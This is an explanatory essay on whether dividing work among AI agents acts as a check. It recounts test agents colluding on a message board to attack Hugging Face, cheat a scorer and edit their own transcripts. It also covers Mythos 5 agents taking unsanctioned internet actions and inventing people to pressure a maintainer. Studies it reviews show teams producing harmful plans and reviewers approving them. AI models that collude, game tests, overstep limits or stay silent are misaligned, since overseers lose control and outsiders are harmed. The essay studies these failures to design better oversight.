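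In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they or their peers were doing something unintended. Some asked themselves whether joining the attack was ethical. These doubts occasionally changed an agent's methods but very rarely stopped it from taking part.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to what others were doing, and none of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board, where the agents reading it belonged to the group that had probably exposed the key.

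The agents that refused to join the attack did too little to support the argument that division guards against risk. When one agent out of several hundred refuses, the rest can carry on without it. To protect Hugging Face, a dissenter would have had to persuade the others, block something they needed, or tell someone who could stop them.

### Quarrels over shared infrastructure

The agents depended on shared files and tools and developed rules for managing them. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposed change. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the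 teammate.

Other cases went less smoothly. One agent announced a higher-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had changed its work despite its request to hold off. It suspected recklessness or malice, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. At least 19 agents, worried about impersonation, adopted cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that messages under one name came from the same sender. They had signed 429 messages by the end of that day.

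None of the disputes that Wijk and colleagues describe appears to have restrained the attack on Hugging Face. The agents argued over who could change a file or when a job should run, but they shared the aim that the file or job served. Most of the disputes were failures of coordination, though the occasional suspicion of sabotage came closer to conflict. Some must have wasted time, but others produced rules that made the group easier to coordinate.

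The attack faded for other reasons. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an external process probably killed them, though they don't know which. The attack had also produced little that was useful for fooling the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

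### What can be inferred from the silence?

The earlier formula for the lone dissenter gives a rough limit on how willing these agents were to report. If 1,200 agents decide independently, the chance that none of them reports drops below 5% once each agent's chance of reporting exceeds about 0.25%. On that assumption, the fact that none did is good evidence that fewer than one in 400 would have reported. If we count only the 700 that joined the attack, the limit rises to about 0.43%.

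But the agents almost certainly didn't decide independently. About 95% of them ran on one research model and most of the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many faced the same kind of impossible task, read the same messages and saw the same peers pressing ahead. The same calculation gives a limit of 26% if their decisions amounted to only ten independent ones, and 95% if they amounted to a single decision. In the single-decision case, we could infer almost nothing from the silence about what the model would do on another occasion.

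Some evidence suggests that the agents varied. *The Hugging Face Cascade* assumes that each agent has a threshold, the number of others that must join the attack before it does. Participation climbed rapidly after a small group acted, which is hard to reproduce if every agent has the same threshold. But agents running on the same model might have had different thresholds because their tasks, budgets and arrival times differed. Different thresholds for joining an attack also don't show that agents differ in their willingness to report one.

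The 1,200 agents were also an unrepresentative sample of the tens of thousands taking the test. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, which might explain why no agent tried to report or stop the swarm. Agents more inclined to object may have been working on their own tasks without knowing there was anything to report. The limit of 0.25% therefore applies at most to agents that had already started to misbehave, and it may badly understate how willing the others were to object.

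The lack of an obvious reporting route also matters. One agent recognised a serious security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." An auditor in a payments team knows that it reports to the finance director, but these agents were taking an automated test and had nobody to report to. Suppose 5% of them would have used a clearly marked reporting channel, but only one in 50 of those would have looked for a route when none was provided. The reporting rate would then be 0.1%, well within the limit, and adding a channel would raise it fiftyfold.

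The missing channel can't be the whole explanation. These agents were very resourceful in pursuing their test scores, and some had access to the internet and email, yet none of those that considered alerting humans tried to find a way. A missing channel also better explains why an agent would give up on reporting than why only a handful considered it at all.

A report from an informant might have exposed the attack much sooner. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing which model was responsible. But OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. On 27 June responders traced unusual activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A willing informant would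 therefore have needed a way to reach someone who understood why the message mattered.

### How much weight can one incident bear?

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study an enormous body of material. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although it had also powered about 5% of the agents they were studying. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The count of three to six agents that considered alerting humans is therefore uncertain, and the stories of coordination may somewhat exaggerate the agents' cleverness.

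The records were good but incomplete. The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. A small share of the agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, apparently as tests, and the investigators couldn't rule out having missed other changes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings, though the investigators stated that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions.

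More fundamentally, the incident had no comparison group. The investigators couldn't run the research model again, so they couldn't see how its agents would behave if they had solvable tasks, no message board, or a clear way to contact a human. The test conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The frequency of misconduct in July is therefore a poor guide to its frequency in ordinary use.

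*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides part of the missing comparison. In its version, half of the agents lacked a key they needed for their work, and a line in the configuration listed a shared message board that nobody had told them to use. Of 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, the first after 62 seconds, and all 35 read other agents' posts. The difference from a comparison condition was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0003). When the instructions banned messages to other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

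This makes it more credible that agents will start to cooperate when they get stuck and discover one another. It is weaker evidence that they would unite in serious wrongdoing, because an agent might readily ask a colleague for a missing key but refuse to join an attack on another company.

### Mythos 5 and cooperation between test runs

A second incident that month involved agents from a different developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

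One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other materials it had created, which later agents found and used. As with the notes that the founder of OpenAI's board passed to its successor, agents could build on one another's work without sharing a memory, in this case across separate test runs.

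The agents cooperated on a much smaller scale than in the OpenAI case. Most of the misconduct came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, a human outside the group, recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

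Mythos 5 also behaved differently from one run to the next, and the unsanctioned actions came from only nine of its 43 runs. So copies of one model, working on similar challenges, don't always misbehave together. But the difference needn't reflect independent judgement. Errors in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, although others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thinks its target is part of a simulation has less reason to object to what another agent is doing.

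## What makes an internal division work as a check?

The agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face had no power to stop the others. Eighteenth-century political writers faced a similar problem when they asked how to divide a government so that one part would restrain another. The French jurist Montesquieu argued in *Spirit of Laws* that people with power keep pushing until they reach a limit, so a government should be arranged so that power checks power. James Madison developed the idea in 1787 and 1788 in newspaper essays defending the proposed US Constitution.

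Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, defended the Constitution against critics who said it mixed the powers of making laws, carrying them out and judging cases, which should be kept separate. He argued that Montesquieu had objected only to one body holding the *whole* of another's power. The British king, for example, could veto laws but couldn't make them. Every American state that Madison examined mixed the powers too, including several whose constitutions declared them separate.

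Madison feared that all the powers would end up in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many". If all ten agents on a payments team can edit the ledger, approve invoices and send money, the team's power is concentrated in this sense, even though ten agents hold it.

The essays and Montesquieu's book suggest four conditions for a working check. A part of the government needs a will of its own, the means to resist the other parts, a motive to use those means, and enough information to know when to use them.

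### A will of its own

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) wanted the members of each department to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Ideally, the people would choose all of them through separate channels. He made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and, since they hold office permanently, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

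The payments team fails this condition in its most obvious design. The coordinator starts the other agents and writes their instructions, so it can replace an auditor that reports too much. The finance director could fix this by writing the auditor's instructions and removing the coordinator's ability to stop or restart the auditor.

Separate appointment may still not be enough. Montesquieu described how Venice gave lawmaking, government and judging to three different councils, but nobles filled all three, which made the councils "almost one and the same power". The division did some good because the nobles sometimes disagreed. Copies of one model may disagree less often. An auditor that runs on a different model would be more independent, though less than the director might hope, because different models share many of the same errors.

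### The means to resist

Madison (1788) argues in *The Federalist 48* that written limits on power are only "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution forbade any branch of government to exercise another's powers, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, and the legislature took over decisions that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had flagrantly broken the constitution in several ways, for instance by changing judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

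An instruction to send only approved payments is a parchment barrier, because the payer can ignore it. The director would do better to have the bank's software reject any transfer that lacks a code only the approver can issue. This gives the approver a share in the payer's function. Madison thought such sharing was necessary because departments with no control over each other could not defend the boundaries between them.

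The auditor has less power. It reads the bank statements after the money has gone, so it can report a bad payment but can't prevent one. It may also depend on the coordinator for computing time. If so, the coordinator can leave it too little to read the statements properly, without breaking any rule.

### A motive to use them

Madison planned to attach officials' personal ambitions to the powers of their offices, so that they would resist each other without the system relying on their virtue. A judge who cared mainly about being an important judge would still defend the court.

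An AI agent has no career to protect unless its designers give it something similar. If the director scores all ten agents on how few invoices the ledger shows as late, the auditor lowers its own score by reporting that someone altered the due dates. Scoring the auditor on confirmed errors would give it a reason to look for them, and perhaps also to report many trivial ones.

Developers can also try to train an agent to care about honest accounts for their own sake, which no constitution can do to a judge. However, if the auditor and the payer run on the same model, a director who can trust the auditor to be honest can probably trust the payer too, and has less need of an auditor. The check is most valuable when the training has failed, but then the auditor's honesty is also in doubt.

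Madison (1787) gave another reason not to rely on good motives alone. He argued in *The Federalist 10* that moral and religious motives restrain individuals poorly and lose force as more people combine. The July attack fits this, since some agents doubted it was ethical but very rarely stayed out of it for that reason.

### Enough information

Montesquieu thought a legislature shouldn't be able to halt the executive's work but must be able to examine how the executive had carried out the laws. Ancient Crete and Sparta lacked this safeguard because their chief magistrates gave no account of what they had done.

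If the auditor receives the ledger from the intake agents and the bank statements from the payer, all its evidence passes through agents it is supposed to check. Even an auditor with a will of its own, and the means and motive to object, can pass a falsified ledger if it sees no other version. It therefore needs statements directly from the bank and original invoices, or at least a sample of them, directly from the suppliers.

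### Why dependence on the people comes first

A payments team could meet all four conditions and still harm its suppliers. The approver, payer and auditor might each guard its own role carefully, yet all find it convenient to pay small suppliers late. Departments have a reason to resist intrusions on their own powers, but that reason doesn't apply when they abuse the public together, because none of them is intruding on another.

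This helps explain why Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and the internal divisions "auxiliary precautions". Voters can remove officials who have harmed them even if those officials have no conflicts with each other. He added the internal divisions because experience had shown that dependence on the people wasn't enough.

In the payments team, the finance director takes the place of the people, since the director can rewrite the agents' instructions or shut them down. But voters suffer when their government abuses its power, whereas the director may benefit from paying suppliers late. The suppliers then have to rely on their contracts, the courts and their ability to stop deliveries. Madison's republic had a similar weakness. Enslaved people had no vote, and the separation of powers did very little to protect them.

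Madison also considered guarding against an oppressive majority by creating a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this offered only precarious security, because such a power might side with the majority or turn against everyone. A director who puts one very capable AI in charge of overseeing the other agents, and then stops paying attention, takes much the same risk.

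### Consent rules, majorities and vetoes

A check also depends on how many members must agree before the group can act. A consent rule gives each member a veto because everyone must approve, while majority rule requires only more than half. Madison was especially worried about factions, groups united by an interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. A majority vote defeats a faction only while the faction is a minority.

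Suppose five agents vote on every change to the ledger. An honest agent mistakenly approves a harmful change 20% of the time and approves a needed correction 90% of the time, independently of the others. A misaligned agent approves every harmful change and rejects every correction.

| Misaligned agents out of five | Harmful change passes: consent rule | Harmful change passes: majority rule | Correction passes: consent rule | Correction passes: majority rule |
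|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 6% | 59% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 18% | 0% | 95% |
| 3 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The consent rule prevents harm far better than majority rule does, but it also makes repairs much harder. Under the consent rule, even five honest agents fail to make a needed correction about four times in ten, and a single misaligned agent can block corrections indefinitely. Under majority rule, one misaligned agent hardly slows corrections, but three control the ledger.

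All of this assumes that honest agents make their mistakes independently. If five honest agents always made the same choice, both rules would let through 20% of harmful changes and 90% of corrections. The consent rule would lose its advantage, because the other four agents would veto only what the first had already vetoed.

Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, or making and amending decisions, from the power of rejecting, or annulling someone else's. He thought the executive needed a power of rejecting to defend itself against the legislature. But Roman tribunes could reject the execution of laws as well as the laws themselves, and he thought this did enormous damage, because urgent work has to continue while people argue. He preferred a single executive for the same reason. Alexander Hamilton later objected that plural executives also hide who is at fault.

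Madison had doubts about giving even a president an absolute veto, because the president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

A veto over changes protects whatever is already in place, including a due date that someone has falsified. A designer can allow for this by requiring both the approver and a matching agent to consent before money is sent or a record is edited, while letting any agent pause a payment and refer it to the director. The director could then decide without any agent's consent, but would have to do so quickly, because a small supplier may go bankrupt while waiting.

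### How honeybees police each other

Evolution has produced internal checks, such as what biologists call worker policing in honeybees. Worker bees are females that don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs, so nearly all the colony's males are sons of the queen. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, explain this behaviour by comparing how closely a worker is related to different males.

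Relatedness here means the share of a worker's genes that a male also carries. Her own son carries half of them, or 0.5. Her brother carries 0.25, because half of her genes came from the queen and he has an even chance of carrying each of those. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. If the queen has mated with *m* males that father equal numbers of workers, two workers have an average relatedness of 0.25 + 0.5/m. A worker's relatedness to an average nephew is therefore

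0.125 + 0.25/m

On relatedness alone, a worker gains by replacing nephews with brothers when the queen has more than two mates. The worker's relatedness to a brother is 0.25. Her average relatedness to a nephew is 0.375 if the queen has one mate, so she should prefer nephews, but it falls to 0.15 with ten mates, so she should then prefer brothers.

A worker would always do best with sons of her own. Each worker therefore has a reason to lay eggs and, when the queen has mated with more than two males (*m* > 2), a reason to destroy other workers' eggs. The check doesn't need selfless members, because a bee that would cheat still gains by stopping other cheats. Workers that are less closely related can therefore end up in a more united colony. Strassmann and Queller add that strong policing may reduce the amount of conflict that occurs, since few workers lay eggs in species where other workers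 remove most worker-laid eggs.

Relatedness is only part of the explanation. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004), Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that policing also evolves because egg-laying workers spend less time on food and brood care, which harms the whole colony. Later comparisons covering more than 100 species found more policing where workers were less closely related, so both causes probably matter.

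Policing can also fail because offenders go undetected. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* describes a colony in which the queen's effective number of mates was 3.53, well above the threshold, but workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. This may be because the species builds large nests of many small chambers, where a few workers can lay eggs without the others being able to, in Montesquieu's terms, examine what they are doing.

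### The parliament of genes

Conflict also occurs inside a single animal. A selfish genetic element is a piece of DNA that gets itself into more offspring at the expense of the animal's other genes, for instance by distorting the ratio of sons to daughters. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that a "parliament of genes" would suppress such elements, because the other genes all lose from the distortion and greatly outnumber the few that gain.

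Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, examined the idea with mathematical models. They found that a gene for suppressing a selfish element spreads when

cost of suppression < cost of the distortion to the animal

In one example, suppression reduces an animal's offspring by 15%, so a selfish element that reduces offspring by 10% would survive and one that reduces them by 20% would disappear. Elements that caused stronger distortions also disappeared faster. Natural selection tended to make selfish elements stronger, which made their suppression more likely. But the majority doesn't always win. *Ancient gene drives* discusses selfish elements that have persisted in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

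A payments team would have a similar threshold if raising an objection took an agent away from its own work. Stopping a large fraud would be worth the interruption, but a thousand small ones might each do too little harm to justify it. The inequality also leaves out harm to outsiders. If a gene made an animal more destructive to its neighbours without harming the animal itself, selection on the animal's other genes would not favour suppressing it.

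A common origin doesn't remove the need to police copies that can change afterwards, as AI agents can when they gather different documents and notes over a long job. Cancer, for example, is a failure to suppress conflict among a body's cells. The cells descend from one fertilised egg and start with almost identical genes, but mutations can cause some of them to multiply in ways that harm the body. Bodies repair damaged DNA, trigger faulty cells to destroy themselves and use immune cells to kill others. A tumour grows when its cells escape these defences.

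*The social organism* (Strassmann and Queller, 2010) extended Leigh's parliament to include parties, which have different interests, and committees, which work on particular tasks. In an AI team, a designer who separates the approver's powers from the payer's has created two committees, but they belong to different parties only if they also have different interests. Venice, for example, had three committees that all belonged to one party. Madison's "will of its own" seems to require something closer to a party.

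### Protecting the whole, or protecting people from it

Policing in an organism protects the whole from its parts. A colony that suppresses egg-laying workers wastes less effort and acts more like a single animal. A constitution with separated powers is meant instead to protect people from the government as a whole, even if this makes the government slower and less united.

AI agents can have both policing and constitutional checks. The file lock that prevents two agents from claiming the same task is policing, and so is a matching agent that catches duplicate payments. Both help the team do whatever it is doing. An approver that refuses to alter due dates, even though the change would improve the team's results, is closer to a constitutional check. A designer can tell the two kinds apart by asking who or what would be harmed if the check failed. If the failure would mainly harm the team's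 own objective, the check is policing.

By this test, most of the rules that OpenAI's agents invented in July count as policing. Ownership claims, countdowns and cryptographic signatures protected the group from its own members' mistakes and helped it coordinate, including in the attack. The veto on the deceptive email came closer to a constitutional check, because it protected a person outside the group.

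The same mechanism can also reduce risk or add to it, depending on the group's goal. As long as the payments team aims to pay correct invoices on time, an auditor that reports deviations protects the suppliers. If the team's goal drifts towards making the ledger look good, an agent that enters the true due dates is now the one deviating. The auditor may then flag those entries for correction, so more effective auditing would make the team more dangerous.

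Policing can still benefit outsiders who have reason to trust the group's goal. Suppliers, for example, benefit from a team that catches its own errors. But they also need protection that still works if the goal changes, such as an approver that answers to the director and can refuse a payment regardless of the team's results.

### Agents that can be copied

Both analogies rest on differences between members that copying can remove. Bees police each other because each worker values her own sons above her brothers, and her brothers above her nephews. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, related animals can come into conflict unless they are clones. Ten AI copies with one shared goal have no reason to cheat each other, so they have nothing to police.

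The copies would have different interests if each cared about its own score. They might then police each other, but only if one agent's cheating harmed another. In July it generally didn't, because one agent could pass its hacking test without making another fail. Although the agents had individual tasks, they still had good reason to help each other cheat.

The parliament of genes also depends on selfish elements being few. An agent with permission to start other agents can change that in minutes. If five agents vote on the ledger and the coordinator starts six copies that share its view, its side can win six to five, or seven to four if the coordinator was already one of the voters. A designer who uses voting therefore has to tie each vote to a role that the director assigned. Genes also had many generations for suppressors to arise and spread, whereas the payments team has only the checks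 that somebody built into it.

Copying also undermines Madison's condition about appointments. Suppose an auditor refuses a harmful change four times out of five, at random. If the coordinator can restart it without its memory and ask again, ten attempts will produce at least one approval 89% of the time. A human judge remembers the last request and may resent being asked twice. For the AI auditor to work as a check, its first refusal has to bind later copies, and the director needs a record of every attempt.

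Madison thought it impracticable to remove the causes of faction by giving all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests. A developer who runs ten copies of one model comes fairly close to doing this. The team may have no internal factions, but suppliers dealing with it still face a single faction. Madison also expected distrust to hinder large groups with dishonest aims, and copies that can predict one another's answers may have less reason to distrust one another.

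Copying gives designers some tools that constitution-makers lacked. Before appointing an auditor, a developer can run it thousands of times on planted forgeries and count how often it reports them, much as researchers do in experiments on agents that review each other's work. The director can also start a new auditor for each case, one that has never exchanged a message with the payer. Montesquieu similarly wanted judges drawn from the people for a limited time, and a tribunal that lasted only as long as necessary. A new copy can't have grown used to the payer's excuses, but it starts with the same inclinations as the old one. If the model doesn't treat altered due dates as a problem, replacing the auditor won't get them reported.

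## Do AI agents correct one another when they work in teams?

An AI auditor that would report altered due dates if asked about them directly may stay quiet in a team, or may object without effect. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, tested whether teams behave as well as their members do alone. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", teams whose members have different roles, message each other and share a goal. In the main experiment, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. On average, the organisations did more effective work than the single agents but behaved less ethically.

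### One agent against a team

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy. Shen and colleagues modelled each request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against real companies or people, so the profitable option was usually harmful. In the organisations, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of roles and had to simulate their discussion on its own before writing.

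In one scenario, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its most profitable customers include lower-income households and certain minority communities, who often refinance, extend their loans or pay late fees. In a published example, the single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer loans and financial education. The organisation of AI agents proposed looking for customers in areas where household incomes were below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the scheme against regulators.

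A panel of seven AI models graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric came from the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, the team's own summary, reports the bank results on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

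The other two tasks were software projects, with outcomes that could be measured without a grader. One system recommended 50 news articles, using data in which false stories attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Compared with the single agents' systems, the teams' news systems drew more views and recommended more misinformation, and their sepsis systems cost less and missed more cases.

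AI graders might have rewarded cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the consultancy proposals. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, without knowing whether a single agent or an organisation had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed.

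Refusals explain only a small part of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned top marks for ethics. Across the consultancy tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the graders' seven-point scale with refusals included and by 2.27 points without them, about 78% of the original gap. The human ratings barely changed, at 0.70 against 0.38.

### How concerns got lost

Dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents assigned only to search the web or project revenues didn't consider them. Agents tended to ignore any constraint that a manager hadn't written into their subtask. A single agent given the whole request almost always reasoned explicitly about the ethics.

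According to the team's documentation, one of the news systems would minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommended articles, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. The formula would have made sense in a tool that flags articles for a moderator, so the agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If so, this was a case of miscoordination, and no agent in the team had a bad goal.

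In the payments team, a coordinator might ask an intake agent to change the due dates to match the payment schedule. The intake agent could do so without knowing that a supplier was waiting to be paid.

Agents that noticed a problem often couldn't get the others to respond. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later emails. Others went along with a harmful suggestion and added a caveat to it. In the bank's case, some agents' concerns led to a section on compliance records, which would protect the bank from its regulators but do nothing for the borrowers.

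The software teams had a more formal check, since a coding agent needed a colleague's approval for its work. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers generally tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed, and requiring approval provides little protection if reviewers don't look for reasons to reject the work.

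Shen and colleagues based these explanations on transcripts, which are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing at a time. For example, they didn't test a team whose manager had to copy every constraint into every subtask, and they left monitor agents to future work.

### Teams with mixed instructions

To study what happens when only some members care about ethics, Shen and colleagues built 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and varied the share of "malicious" members, whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics. They also varied who could email whom and whether the team had a hierarchy, but these made much less difference than the share of malicious members.

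A larger share of benign agents made the proposals more ethical but less effective. The best trade-offs all came from teams that were entirely benign or entirely malicious, meaning no other team could beat them on ethics without doing worse on business value, or the reverse. Adding a few malicious agents to a benign team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business value.

So benign members seem to have weakened bad plans without blocking them. This makes a divided team somewhat better than one united around a bad goal, but worse than one united around a good goal. The experiment used agents that had openly received bad instructions. An agent that had acquired a misaligned goal in training might hide it, which would give the other agents less to object to.

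### Does training each agent better fix the team?

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. In two of the three settings the gap nearly closed:

| Setting | Organisation's ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Organisation's ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
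| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, about 0.21, so teams remained as far behind single agents as before. In two consultancy scenarios, about a car plant and an election, a few Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages do not show.

Most of the comparisons using OpenAI's models showed no gap between teams and single agents, but this doesn't mean that the teams had better checks. GPT-4.1 produced unethical proposals even when it worked alone, so there was little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its organisations were less effective than its single agents. When the researchers graded the proposals against OpenAI's published rules for its models, they found differences in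 only some scenarios.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites this research to argue that well-behaved systems can form a badly behaved collective. The Opus 4.1 results support that claim. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that training the members better can sometimes improve the team too, although one would have to test the team to know whether it had.

### Reviewers that see different documents

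In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) tried to get reliable work from unreliable agents by controlling what each could see. In this system for writing documents, an agent called the Composer drafts the text from a set of sources. The Corroborator sees the draft and the sources, and checks that the sources support every claim. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense to someone who hasn't read the sources.

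The software enforces these limits. The Critic has no function for retrieving source documents, so it can't consult them whatever its instructions are. A draft reaches the Critic only if the Corroborator finds it substantiated, and the system accepts it only if the Critic scores it about 85 or higher out of 100. Otherwise the draft goes back to the Composer with comments.

Across 474 small writing tasks, the Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and judged that 52% contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with a full record of scores, the score the Critic gave rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last.

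In one case the Composer had to write a literature review from a raw list of search results that didn't contain enough information for one. The Corroborator rejected the first draft, in which the Composer invented themes, and the second, which admitted the problem but offered nothing in place of a review. The third only listed the papers, and the Critic gave it 28 points. In the fourth, the Composer refused, without being told to, to fabricate a review. It set out four alternatives instead, and this draft scored 85.

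These results are encouraging, but there was no control group. Waites says the system still needs to be compared with a single agent doing all the jobs, and with reviewers who are merely told not to look at the sources. No independent expert checked the verdicts. A Corroborator that chose at random would also accept about half the documents, so the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents isn't good evidence of genuine quality control, though Waites treats it as a sign of it. The rise in scores is also partly built in, because the Composer revises until the Critic is satisfied. The system drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, and had read about institutional design before it wrote up the Composer's refusal.

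The broader idea of controlling agents through an institution's rules, regardless of what goes on inside the agents, is much older than language models. According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), researchers in that tradition asserted that their guarantees held by construction, and if they verified them at all, they did so formally.

Suppose that Waites's reviewers really did work better than those of Shen and colleagues. There are several possible reasons:

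- The Corroborator could stop a draft, whereas an objector in the consultancy could only send an email that others were free to ignore.
- Finding unsupported claims was the Corroborator's whole job, and its instructions told it to be blunt and tough. The reviewers on the software teams also had their own code to write, and their colleagues were waiting for approval.
- It is easier to compare a claim with a source than to decide whether a business plan is fair.
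- A person supervised every project in Waites's system and could settle disputes between agents.
- Waites used Claude 4.5 models, and the consultancy's ethics gap almost disappeared with a model from that generation.

The first two reasons match the conditions of having the means and the motive to resist. But nobody has varied these features separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

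Waites's reviewers might also have approved the bank's lending plan. The bank's own data supported the claim that poorer borrowers were more profitable, so the Corroborator would have had no reason to call it fabricated. The Critic would have compared the plan with the assignment, which asked for higher profits. For a team to catch harm to borrowers, some reviewer must have that job and the power to hold up the plan.

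### When agents follow the majority

Agents can also abandon a sound opinion because the others disagree with it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of groups of agents choosing between two opinions. At each step the program picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of their own earlier choices. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from gun control to cats and dogs.

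Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own preference for A.

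With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time, and the group soon settles on A. If 95% of the group supports B, the same agent chooses A only 6% of the time. Support for B can then stay at around 94% for a very long time, even though every member leans towards A.

A group can get stuck like this if β is greater than 1 and the preference is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

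For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If the agents prefer A more strongly than that, the group returns to A from any starting point. The share of opinion pairs within the limit was over 60% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5-Mini. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups on the wrong side, the formula correctly predicted which ones would stay there.

A temporary minority can be enough to change a group's opinion even after the minority leaves. In one simulation, researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents switched sides and didn't switch back after the stubborn ones left. On a question about renewable energy, where the model's own preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some other cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were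 enough to change its opinion.

The number of stubborn agents needed to shift a group depends heavily on which way the ordinary agents lean. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the researchers' equations imply that it would take about 20 stubborn agents to move a group of 50 from A to B. Once the group was stuck at B, about three stubborn supporters of A could bring it back.

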